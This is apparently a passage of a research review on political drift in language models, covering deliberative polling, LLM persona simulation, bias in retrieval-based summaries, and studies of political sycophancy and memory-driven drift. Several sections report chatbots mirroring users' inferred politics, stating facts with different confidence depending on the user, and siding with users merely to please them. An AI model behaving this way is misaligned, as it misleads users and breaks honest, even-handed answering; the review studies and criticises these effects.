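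The briefing could also bias the results, because whoever writes it decides which arguments count as the strongest on each side. In Dallas, the advisory committee and experts with opposing views checked the booklet, which did not link proposals to parties or candidates. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, the booklet is unlikely to have leaned left or right throughout, but it could have leaned left on immigration and right on taxes, for example. The experiment used only one set of briefings, so it can't show how much the results would have changed with a different set approved by another balanced committee.

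The effect may also come from the discussion rather than the reading. Fishkin and colleagues largely accept this, citing earlier work that separated the parts of the process and found little or no change in people who only received information. They add that information alone is likely to backfire among partisans, but that claim rests partly on the 2010 study of corrections whose main finding later researchers mostly failed to replicate. Fishkin and colleagues say that people who expect to explain their views to others try harder to be accurate, and that meeting opponents on equal terms makes people like them more. In transcripts from a third poll, Goyal and colleagues found some evidence that discussion matters. Groups moved towards the positions their speakers supported, especially when the speakers gave reasons, and even members who had not spoken on the topic moved that way. These are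 correlations, so something else about the groups could explain them.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this happens when group members mostly hear arguments for one side and compare themselves with others who share their views. Deliberative polls try to prevent both with mixed groups, balanced briefings and confidential answers. This seems to have worked in Dallas, but results elsewhere are mixed. In the online polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, participants' opinions moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation, in which roughly equal numbers reported more polarization and less.

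Most of the changes faded. By July 2020, ten months after the Dallas weekend, the average policy score had moved back from 3.87 to 4.05, and the remaining difference disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party had faded similarly. The organizers acknowledged in Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, a document about a later poll, that people go back to their old opinions "to some degree".

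Shortly before the 2020 election, however, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6 percent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting increase in political engagement, and estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views added only about 2 points to Biden's support. They argue that a deliberative poll serves its purpose even if the changes in opinion fade, because it is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of using such polls to consult the public, but it does not support the hope that one weekend will make a country less divided.

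### The same briefings given to models

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave the Dallas briefings to five language models and told them to answer as the 526 participants. They were testing silicon sampling, which replaces survey respondents with models that play particular people. The experiment also allows an unusually direct comparison of models and people, because both received the same material and answered the same questions.

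Each prompt described one participant by party and 12 other characteristics, such as age, education, income and state. The model answered each question with a number from 0 to 10, once without a briefing and once with one in its context. The second prompt did not include the first answer. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as each of the 526 participants, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions as each of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered 20 questions as each of 100 participants.

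The main results come from five statements about "those people", which Wali and Tayyab take to mean the other party. Four of the statements are critical, such as "They just don't know enough", so Wali and Tayyab interpret more agreement as more hostility.

| Who answered | Average change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People in Dallas | -0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -1.04 |
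| Llama 3.3 70B | -1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that every model failed to imitate people. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, DeepSeek hardly moved, and the other three moved in the right direction but five to seven times as far as people did. GPT-5.1 became more hostile whether it was playing Democrats, Republicans or independents, so the pattern did not favour one party.

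### The control with pasta, gardening and chess

A further test changes how these figures should be read. Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on the history of pasta, gardening and chess, and repeated the questions with GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Both models became less hostile by 0.75 points. An article about chess contains no reason to think better of one's political opponents, so this shift must come from having a text in the prompt at all. The effect of the political content is what remains after subtracting it:

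GPT-5.1: +0.50 − (−0.75) = +1.25

Gemini 2.0 Flash: −1.36 − (−0.75) = −0.61

On this reading, the political content made GPT-5.1's answers much more hostile than the headline figure suggests, and irrelevant reading explains more than half of Gemini's apparent overreaction. Wali and Tayyab also conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, but they describe the 0.75-point shift as another overreaction and do not subtract it from Gemini's result. The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that the effect of reading any text and the effect of its content add together. Two different models also gave the same figure to two decimal places, a surprising match that a replication should check. The researchers did not run this control on Claude, Llama or DeepSeek, so nobody knows how much of those models' changes came from the briefing's content.

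The averages also contain a scoring problem. One of the five statements is friendly, saying that "those people" have good reasons for their views. More agreement with it means less hostility, but the averages score it like the critical statements. People's agreement with it rose by a full point, which cancelled about half of their movement on the others. With that item reversed, the average change is about -0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and -1.31 for Gemini. Gemini therefore moved about twice as far as people did, rather than six times as far, as the uncorrected averages suggest. Wali and Tayyab list changes for each statement only for people and these two models, so readers can't correct the other figures this way.

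People and models may not have been answering the same question, either. Fishkin and colleagues describe these items as being about people "who disagree with you strongly", but the prompts for the models said only "those people", which is ambiguous when the model has just read about immigration.

Wali and Tayyab ran a version that named the other party, using only the Democratic and Republican participants. Gemini's change was -0.34, compared with about -1.53 for the same participants under the vague wording. GPT-5.1's change was +0.24, compared with about +0.39. The reversal therefore remained under the clearer wording, but most of Gemini's shift disappeared.

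When the statements named the participant's own party, GPT-5.1 became 1.09 points less critical of it, and Gemini became 0.42 points more critical. Wali and Tayyab attribute these patterns to what they call self-sycophancy, in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the person it is playing instead of reasoning from the briefing. This fits GPT-5.1, whose imaginary partisans became kinder to their own side and harsher to the other. It fits Gemini less well. Wali and Tayyab say Gemini's answers follow a stereotype of favouring one's own party, but Gemini agreed more with mostly critical statements about that party, which suggests the opposite.

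A more basic weakness of the comparison with people is that the participants in Dallas spent a weekend talking to one another, while the models only read. If reading alone changes people's views very little, the right human benchmark is closer to zero, and DeepSeek may have behaved most like a human reader. Wali and Tayyab also added a simulated discussion, in which the model saw statements attributed to other participants. This reduced GPT-5.1's shift from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to people's, but increased Gemini's from 6.5 to 18 times the human figure.

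### What the experiment says about policy positions

Five statements about opponents are a narrow basis for conclusions about political drift, and the 47 policy questions are closer to the subject. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the policy questions, a much lower rate than on the statements about opponents, where it did so on four of the five. The difference is weak evidence because there are so few statements, and it is not significant once Wali and Tayyab correct for the number of tests they ran.

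The models' policy answers were also more stable than people's. People gave the same rating before and after on about a third of policy questions, while the models did so on 50 to 76 percent. When a model changed its answer, it usually moved by one point. Part of this difference is probably noise, since people rarely use an 11-point scale consistently, and Wali and Tayyab set the models to give their most probable answer every time.

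The models gave all of these answers while playing someone else. A model playing a 45-year-old Republican is predicting what such a person would say, and it could predict that the person would become angrier after reading about immigration without changing its own position. Wali and Tayyab also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and allowed only numerical answers. Someone who uploads the same booklet to an assistant and asks for its view would be using the assistant quite differently.

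### Whether three balanced articles give a balanced answer

Assistants summarize articles more often than they simulate voters. Lai, Zou and colleagues tested in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) whether the slant of news articles carries over into a summary when the sources include all sides. Their benchmark, PoliFrameQA, has 1,907 questions about American politics, each paired with a left, a centre and a right article on the same event. They kept only questions that a reader could answer from any one of the three articles.

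GPT-4o-mini answered each question from each article separately, and another model then split the answers into about 71,400 short facts. Roughly two-thirds of these appeared in more than one side's answer. A classifier judged which of the remaining facts might sway a reader because of how the article had selected or emphasized them. The researchers call these facts biased, though they may be true. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were biased, and the classifier agreed with their majority label about as well, so the labels are useful for comparing systems but not for judging a single fact.

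A model then answered each question with all three articles in its context. Lai and colleagues scored the answer in three ways:

- Coverage = unbiased facts from the articles that appear in the answer ÷ all unbiased facts from the articles
- Bias ratio = biased facts that appear in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer
- Selective bias for one side = that side's biased facts that appear in the answer ÷ all of that side's biased facts

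Suppose the articles contain 20 unbiased facts, and the right-leaning article adds two biased ones. An answer with ten of the unbiased facts and one of the biased facts has a coverage of 50 percent, a bias ratio of one in eleven, and a selective bias of 50 percent for the right. Researchers need all three measures because an answer with almost no facts can avoid bias.

In most cases, the models reproduced between half and two-thirds of each side's biased facts. On the full set of questions, four models repeated 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more of the right's biased facts than of the centre's. The gap was not significant for any single model, and because all four read the same articles, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. On a subset of 500 questions, the pattern did not hold for every model, and several newer models repeated the centre's biased facts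 most. Lai and colleagues still say the models amplify the right's framing more than the centre's, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

They then tried to reduce the bias in two small models. Two methods changed only the prompt: one explained how left, centre and right reporting differ, and the other asked for neutrality. The other two methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the model further on pairs of answers with different amounts of bias. DPO does this without a separate reward model. All figures are percentages.

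| Model and method | Coverage | Bias ratio | Selective bias, left | Selective bias, centre | Selective bias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 44.7 | 7.9 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Explanation of the sides | 43.7 | 7.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| Request for neutrality | 43.7 | 6.7 | 58.9 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| RLHF | 40.4 | 6.4 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 62.3 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 2.6 | 57.4 | 62.7 | 60.9 |
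| Qwen2 7B, unchanged | 54.0 | 10.0 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| Explanation of the sides | 44.8 | 7.1 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Request for neutrality | 42.8 | 6.7 | 62.0 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 20.6 | 2.4 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

Every method lowered both the bias ratio and coverage, and DPO cut coverage by half or more. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly shortened the answers instead of filtering out biased facts. Their DPO training makes this plausible, because it favoured answers that reproduced fewer biased facts but did not penalize the loss of unbiased ones. A model can meet that goal by including fewer facts of every kind, which is easier than telling the two kinds apart.

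But shorter answers can't fully explain the falling bias ratio. If an answer lost biased and unbiased facts at the same rate, its ratio would stay the same. If it became shorter but kept about 60 percent of each side's biased facts, as the DPO rows suggest, the ratio should rise. The answers may have contained more material from outside the articles, which would dilute the biased facts. Among the eight models whose answer lengths Lai and colleagues report, Llama 2 had the lowest bias ratio and the longest answers. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation, but they show that reducing bias by this measure also reduced the useful information in the answers.

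Lai and colleagues compared models from the same family that differed about tenfold in size. The larger models reproduced more of every side's biased facts, by 3 to 12.5 points, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading assistants.

### What balance in the input secures

Balanced sources protect against one kind of slant, which arises when one side's case is missing or outnumbered. In the retrieval experiment with added passages, balancing the documents removed most of the shift in Claude's answers. PoliFrameQA is consistent with this, since no model clearly favoured one side when given an article from each side.

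An answer can be balanced between the sides and still contain a lot of slanted material from both. If it repeats 60 percent of the left's biased facts and 60 percent of the right's, neither side has an advantage, but the reader gets two partisan accounts when a plain description might have been more useful. The two accounts won't cancel out for a reader who finds one more convincing, and PoliFrameQA did not test readers.

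Balanced reading can also shift an assistant's position, and a developer who sees this can't assume that something has gone wrong. People in Dallas read briefings that a mixed committee had approved, and came away more favourable to refugees and less favourable to a $15 minimum wage. If one side of a question has better arguments, a good reader will move towards that side. An assistant's shift needs another explanation if irrelevant text of the same length also produces it, or if the same briefing moves two assistants in opposite directions, as the Dallas briefings did with GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

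A more direct test would ask an assistant with no assigned persona for its own ratings of the 47 proposals, several times before and several times after it read the Dallas briefings. For comparison, the test would also need a neutral text of equal length and a second balanced briefing by different authors. If the two briefings moved the assistant to different positions, the cause would probably be how their authors chose and worded the arguments.

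## How the user's own politics shift the answers

An assistant's context includes the user's words, even when every document it reads is balanced. Users reveal their politics through the terms they choose, the assumptions in their questions, what they say about themselves, and earlier conversations that the product has stored. The assistant's answers may then shift towards the views these clues suggest, which is political sycophancy. Unlike the shifts that follow reading books or lists of arguments, this can happen when the user hasn't argued for anything.

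### Why training can reward agreement

Some of the effect could come from pre-training alone. People who write "illegal immigrants" probably favour stricter enforcement more often than people who write "undocumented migrants", so a model that learns to predict text may associate each term with a position. Training on human preferences can also make a model more likely to agree with users in general.

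Developers commonly fit a reward model's scores to raters' choices with this formula:

Probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. Suppose raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the one that agrees with the opinion in the prompt 60 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to score the agreeing answer about 0.4 higher. The preference is mild, but it applies to every such prompt, and the developer trains the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. The assistant can therefore end up agreeing much more than 60 percent of the time, unless the training limits how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

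*Framing the Narrative* cites earlier studies that support this explanation. In one, preference training made models more likely to give the answer a user preferred. In another, larger models and instruction-tuned models agreed more with users who called themselves liberal or conservative. But the ten models in *Framing the Narrative* differ in too many ways to show which stage of training is responsible. Finding out would require comparing versions of the same model from successive stages. Post-training can also reduce political slant, as it did in *The Neutral Mask*.

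### Loaded words and loaded premises

*Framing the Narrative* introduces POLI-SHIFT, a test that covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Seven open-weight models and three closed ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna) answered on a five-point scale and in free text. Three judge models scored the free text on the same scale, and their combined ratings correlated at 0.85 with those of human annotators.

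To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers wrote each question in two versions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average, in the direction the wording suggested. The effect was largest on Gaza and gun control, at about one point, and smallest on immigration, at 0.28. The terms are not perfect synonyms, since "illegal" describes the migrants as well as naming them, but the policy question was the same in both versions.

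When the terms changed, the open-weight models switched sides in 16.9 percent of pairs, compared with 4.2 percent for the closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs on the five-point questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent. Some reversals may be noise, because models sometimes contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. The 0.74-point average is more reliable, since random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

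Loaded premises had a larger apparent effect, 1.14 points. One version of a question might mention the pressure that immigration puts on public services, and the other its contribution to economic growth. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for vocabulary because the model was rating its agreement with two different statements on the five-point scale.

Suppose a model holds that immigration both strains services and helps the economy, so it rates its agreement with each statement as a 4. The researchers reverse the score for the restrictive statement, so its 4 becomes a 2. This produces a two-point "shift", although the model's opinion never changed. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the figure as a difference in politically oriented agreement. In free text, an answer to a question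 about pressure on services will discuss that pressure, which a judge may score as support for restriction. So the figures of 1.14 and 0.74 don't show that assumptions influence models more than vocabulary does.

In the third test, the researchers kept the question the same and put a short biography of the user before it. They combined political ideology with race, gender, age and education to make 2,700 profiles. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. Race, gender, age and education made little difference, so the models responded mainly to the politics the user had stated.

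Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the biography prompts and failed more often when the user appeared conservative, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. But answering one side's supporters less often is still treating users differently because of their politics, even if the average scores don't reflect this difference.

### A political label and a stated opinion

The biographies in POLI-SHIFT described the user but didn't give the user's opinion on the question. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of identity and opinion separately. They used 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position on a policy. Thirteen models commented on each item alone, with a description of the user as one of nine political types, with a first-person opinion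 that didn't identify its author, and with both the description and the opinion. Three judge models scored the comments from -10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's political type. Most also moved towards an opinion the user stated, but the models that responded most to one signal often responded least to the other (the correlation between the two rankings was -0.76). For Kimi-K2.5, the gap between comments written for right-leaning and left-leaning users was 15.8 points, but its comments moved against a stated opinion, with a gap of -5.2. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 for political type and 10.3 for stated opinion. A developer who tested Kimi only with stated opinions would wrongly conclude that it hardly moves towards users' politics.

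The label describing the user gives better evidence of sycophancy than the opinion does. The opinions argued for one side using facts from the news item, so the argument itself might have changed a model's answer. The label contains no argument about the policy, so a model that changes its answer after reading it must be responding to the user's likely preferences.

When a prompt included both a label for the user's politics and an opinion from the user, the shift was close to the larger of the shifts each produced alone, and smaller than their sum. When the label and the opinion conflicted, the answers sometimes moved toward the label. For example, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved nearly 7 points to the right when a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion.

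The judges also recorded whether a comment treated only one position as defensible and whether it left out one side's facts or arguments.

| Information about the user | Only one position treated as defensible | One side's case left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Political type | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that shifts caused by a label are harder to detect because the comments look more balanced. The user may also be unaware that the assistant has guessed their preferences.

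These effects would probably differ in size in ordinary use. The system prompt described the background of the user the model was writing for, which came close to inviting it to tailor the comment. The description was a whole paragraph on the group's typical members and politics, far more than most users reveal in passing. GPT-4.1 wrote the news items and opinions, and the judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 comments. The finding that the two signals affect models differently is more reliable than the exact ranking of the models.

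### What models infer from real conversations

Most people don't start by telling an assistant their politics. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students asked an average of 90 questions each, mostly not about politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, once with a student's chat history in the context and once without. The students saw both explanations in random order and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own political views.

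Adding the history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. The ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's politics. To check whether it could, the researchers asked the model to describe the student's politics and had the student judge the description. When the description was very accurate, the model's explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher for matching the student's views than when the model could infer nothing. Claude's description was at least somewhat accurate for 45 percent of students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71 percent.

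This measures perceived mirroring, and its link with the accuracy of the models' descriptions may have another cause. Models may describe students more accurately when the students' views resemble the models' default answers, and those students would like the explanations even without the history. The regression can't rule this out because it relates accuracy only to ratings of explanations written with the history. The students also rated the two explanations differently in 48 percent of pairs, but we can't tell how much of that was noise without a second explanation written under the same conditions.

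Jain and colleagues also tested non-political advice, using situations where an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They gave the models either the user's full conversation history or a short profile distilled from it, with an instruction to personalize. The profile raised the share of answers that found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4. The full history raised it by 12 and 2 points respectively, and unrelated conversations of the same length raised Gemini's share by 9. A summary of the user combined with an instruction to use it therefore seems to matter more than the conversation itself. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full history.

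Mirroring appeared much more often when the conversation was political. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never named their ideology, but the chatbots moved towards the users' initial viewpoints in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

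### The Princeton field audit

A team at Princeton University tested ChatGPT with its memories of real users, in the product those users normally use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections.

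The participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers didn't share this with ChatGPT, though it could have inferred some of it from earlier conversations. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent prepared questions through their own ChatGPT account. Some questions were about where the candidates stood on an issue or how tariffs had affected the country, and others were about local election news. The voting-advice questions were about whom to vote for given a stated priority, such as the cost of living.

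ChatGPT answered each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated all four answers together, in random order, from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told which answers had used memory. Participants could read every answer and hide personal details before sharing it.

The researchers asked each question twice under each setting to see how much the ratings varied by chance. They measured the distance between the ratings of an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the distance between two answers under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This measure counts movement in either direction. The net movement towards the participant's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, about the same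 as if one answer in twelve had moved a single point towards that party and the rest had stayed the same.

The judges found that only 2 of the 576 answers to voting-advice questions openly backed a candidate. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so two cases are too few to show that memory was the cause.

The team found no substantial differences in tone or sources and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasized. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the researchers as reporting that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The slant changed most for questions about the news. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier noted that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the presentation of news.

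The two published examples show much larger shifts than the averages. For a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy, ChatGPT's answer scored 0 without memory and -3 with memory, when it backed the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs, memory moved the rating from -1.5 to 0, which brought the answer closer to the user's party and also made it neutral. The team's statement that personalized answers "contain more partisan slant" is therefore too strong, because the 0.12 figure measures how much the answers differ from each other, not how far they are from neutral.

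The researchers warn that their numbers may change as they refine the data and methods. The evidence for movement towards the user's party (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence for the overall difference (p < 0.001). The judges could also have recognized some personalized answers from their content, even though the answers were unlabelled. Members of a separate team studying how chatbots' election answers vary between users told Hsu that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

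### Why the effect is smaller outside the laboratory

The laboratory and field results can be compared only roughly because they use different scales. If answers to Democrats and Republicans each moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, the gap between them would grow by about 0.17 points, or 3 percent of the Princeton scale. In POLI-SHIFT, the gap between liberal and conservative users covered 15 percent of the scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 37 percent for the most responsive model. The laboratory effect was therefore at least five times as large.

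Much of the difference probably arises because ChatGPT has little information about most users' politics. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Only 7 percent contained specially protected data, such as health information, according to *Studie* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the research. European law also puts political opinions in this category, so entries that openly state one should be rarer still. ChatGPT may infer a user's politics from other details, but these are a weaker signal than a biography placed just before the question. If memory revealed the politics of only half the Princeton participants, and affected only their answers, an average shift of 0.10 would mean 0.20 for that half.

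ChatGPT may not save even strong political opinions to its memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a political identity by repeating statements about abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes up to ten times. ChatGPT saved none of these statements until the researchers discussed the reasons for them at length, and it never saved their support for gun rights, which they expressed in 11 messages. Once the accounts had political memories, answers on other subjects changed too. The Republican account's answers referred more to the economy and local matters, and the Democratic account's more to democracy and global matters. The comparison was qualitative and used only eight questions, so it is better evidence of how such an effect might look than of its size.

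The type of question matters too. Fu and colleagues asked models for an opinion, and POLI-SHIFT often made them choose a point on a scale. The Princeton questions mostly asked for information, which gives a model less opportunity to take a position. ChatGPT also has its own system prompt and post-training, and the closed models in POLI-SHIFT generally responded less to a user's ideology than the open-weight ones.

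The field audit measured the effect of memory but not of the user's own vocabulary and assumptions, because all participants sent questions that the researchers had written. It also didn't include long political conversations like those in *AI Pandering*. Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations, in which users reveal their politics in small talk, fall between these two kinds of study. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the audit's comparison answers may already have been slightly personalized. The Princeton figure is the best available estimate of what memory alone does in ChatGPT, but political sycophancy as a whole could be considerably larger.

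### When adapting to the user is legitimate

An assistant is often more useful when it takes some account of its user. If someone says that drug prices matter most to them and asks which candidate to support, a good answer compares the candidates on drug prices. A soybean farmer who asks about tariffs may reasonably want to hear about soybean exports first. If those exports have fallen, the answer will look more critical of tariffs than the one a steelworker gets, and a judge that scores only political slant could misclassify the difference as sycophancy.

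An assistant should adapt its answers to the user's circumstances and stated priorities, not to the opinions it expects them to hold. The farmer and the steelworker should get the same account of what tariffs did to the economy as a whole, given with the same confidence. Giving a Republican farmer a more favourable account than a Democratic one would be political sycophancy, even if both were happy with the answer. By this standard, the chatbots in *AI Pandering* went wrong when they expressed different confidence in the same facts. The shift in the Princeton audit is harder to classify, because a change in emphasis could be a response to either the user's priorities or their expected opinions.

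Jain and colleagues argue that the right amount of mirroring depends on the task. Some may help in personal advice, but in a political discussion they want the assistant to recognize the user's views and also introduce others where appropriate. Guessing at someone's opinions can fail even when the aim is to give users what they want. Fu and colleagues tested cases where a user's politics conflicted with the argument they had just made. When a conservative had made a left-leaning argument, some models wrote a more right-wing comment, following the stereotype instead of what the person had said.

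Developers can't yet easily keep useful personalization while removing the harmful kind. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with several memory systems on questions designed to invite too much agreement. On moral and social dilemmas, where a score of 100 meant the assistant never sided with the user merely to please them, GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without memory and between 43 and 51 with it. The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models gave those notes more weight than the question. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly, and often made the assistant worse at using memory when it should.

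Cen, who worked on *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), told Fortune (2025) that it could be better for an assistant to begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape what follows. Users would then know what they said that changed the answer, which they usually can't know when the change comes from memory. But this wouldn't prevent sycophancy later in the conversation, and users would have to repeat relevant details that the product already has.

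## Whether drift lasts: memory, groups of agents and retraining

A shift in an assistant's answers normally ends when the text that caused it leaves the context. If a user opens a new chat with memory switched off, the assistant starts again from the same weights and system prompt, whatever the user uploaded the day before. Drift lasts only if something carries the material, or its effect, into later conversations.

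Until a developer trains a new version of the model, drift can persist or spread only through text that someone could in principle read, such as a saved memory, a note an agent wrote for its next task, or a message from another agent. A new version could also pick up the drift from training on old conversations or on web pages that assistants helped write.

The only direct evidence of political drift in a deployed product is for saved memory, where the Princeton field audit found a small shift towards the user's party. In laboratory experiments, agents' notes and messages have been associated with political shifts. Political text in training data seems to affect commercial models. It is plausible that drift in conversations also feeds back into later models, but this has not been shown.

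### Saved memories

Persuasion in people usually fades, but a sentence saved in a product's memory stays the same unless the product rewrites or deletes it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarizes its memory can gradually distort it. When a system searches a fixed store, a mistake affects one answer, but a mistake in a rewritten memory carries into the next rewrite. Suppose a bakery owner complains about a new sugar tax. The product might save "opposes the sugar tax", shorten this to "opposes new taxes", and later merge it with other notes as "fiscal conservative". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the owner never said anything like the last one. The paper's analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often this happens to political remarks.

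Experiments outside politics show that an agent's memories can influence unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 professional tasks in which an agent had to choose the settings of a software tool. The agent also had memories of the user's private life that were irrelevant to the task. In one case, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to decide how thoroughly to check a large product catalogue before merging it. The researchers counted how many important settings were worse than the ones the agent chose without memories. With memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, the eight models chose worse values for 38 to 83 percent of these settings, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories of the same length and format.

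These are worst-case figures, because a language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to provoke as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect came from shared wording, as when a memory mentioned a "quick" read and a setting was called "quick". When Dabas and colleagues removed this overlap by replacing the memories with ones from other scenarios about the same trait, 85 percent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4.

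The drift persisted when Dabas and colleagues let three common memory systems decide what to store and retrieve. These systems often stored a user's preference as a general instruction and left out the setting in which the user had expressed it, so the model could no longer tell when the preference didn't apply. The same could happen with political views. If a user complained about planning rules for a garden shed, the product could save "prefers less regulation", and an agent might then apply that preference when summarizing a banking bill. The researchers did not test cases of this kind.

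*DRIFTLENS* (2026) found a similar effect on the reasoning in models' answers. In four models, saved facts about the user that were irrelevant to the question changed the reasoning by more than the noise floor, and the changes were medium to large. Further training reduced the effect, but unevenly, and it made the models somewhat less helpful and capable.

### What BeliefShift measures

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark for opinion drift over many conversations. It has 2,400 simulated histories, a quarter of them about politics. Each history has 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart. In some sessions the user encounters new evidence, in some they contradict themselves, and in others nothing happens that should change their mind. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a session and estimated the user's current opinions on several scales from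 -1 to +1. Human annotators had already recorded the correct values.

The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can follow a user's changing opinions. It doesn't measure the model's own political position, and it can't show that a model changed the user's mind, because people or another model wrote the conversations in advance. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless take the results as evidence that current products nudge their users.

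Their drift score has another problem. In sessions without new evidence, the score is 1 minus the similarity between the direction the model's estimate moved and the direction the user's recorded opinion moved. If the recorded opinion didn't move, the model gets a perfect score whatever it did. If the opinion moved slightly, a model that followed it correctly loses points. This formula could partly explain the reported conflict between tracking real changes and resisting drift.

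The results on tracking users' opinions are more useful. When the models also received the five most relevant earlier sessions, their accuracy after the user had seen new evidence rose by an average of 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o improved from 0.71 to 0.83. In the three models with results by subject, accuracy was lowest on politics. Memory thus helps an assistant identify its user's current opinions, which political sycophancy depends on. BeliefShift leaves open whether the assistant then moves towards those opinions.

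### Notes that agents leave for later

An agent on a long job often runs out of context before it finishes. A common solution is to have it write down what it has learned, so that a new instance can read the notes and continue. Drift can pass to the new instance through these notes, without involving a user's profile.

Imas and colleagues tested whether such notes could pass on a political shift in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that they were "Worker C" on a team that summarized technical documents. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. For the other half, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. All the agents then answered a political survey on a seven-point scale. Those whose work was repeatedly rejected expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and attitudes shifted by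 about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not.

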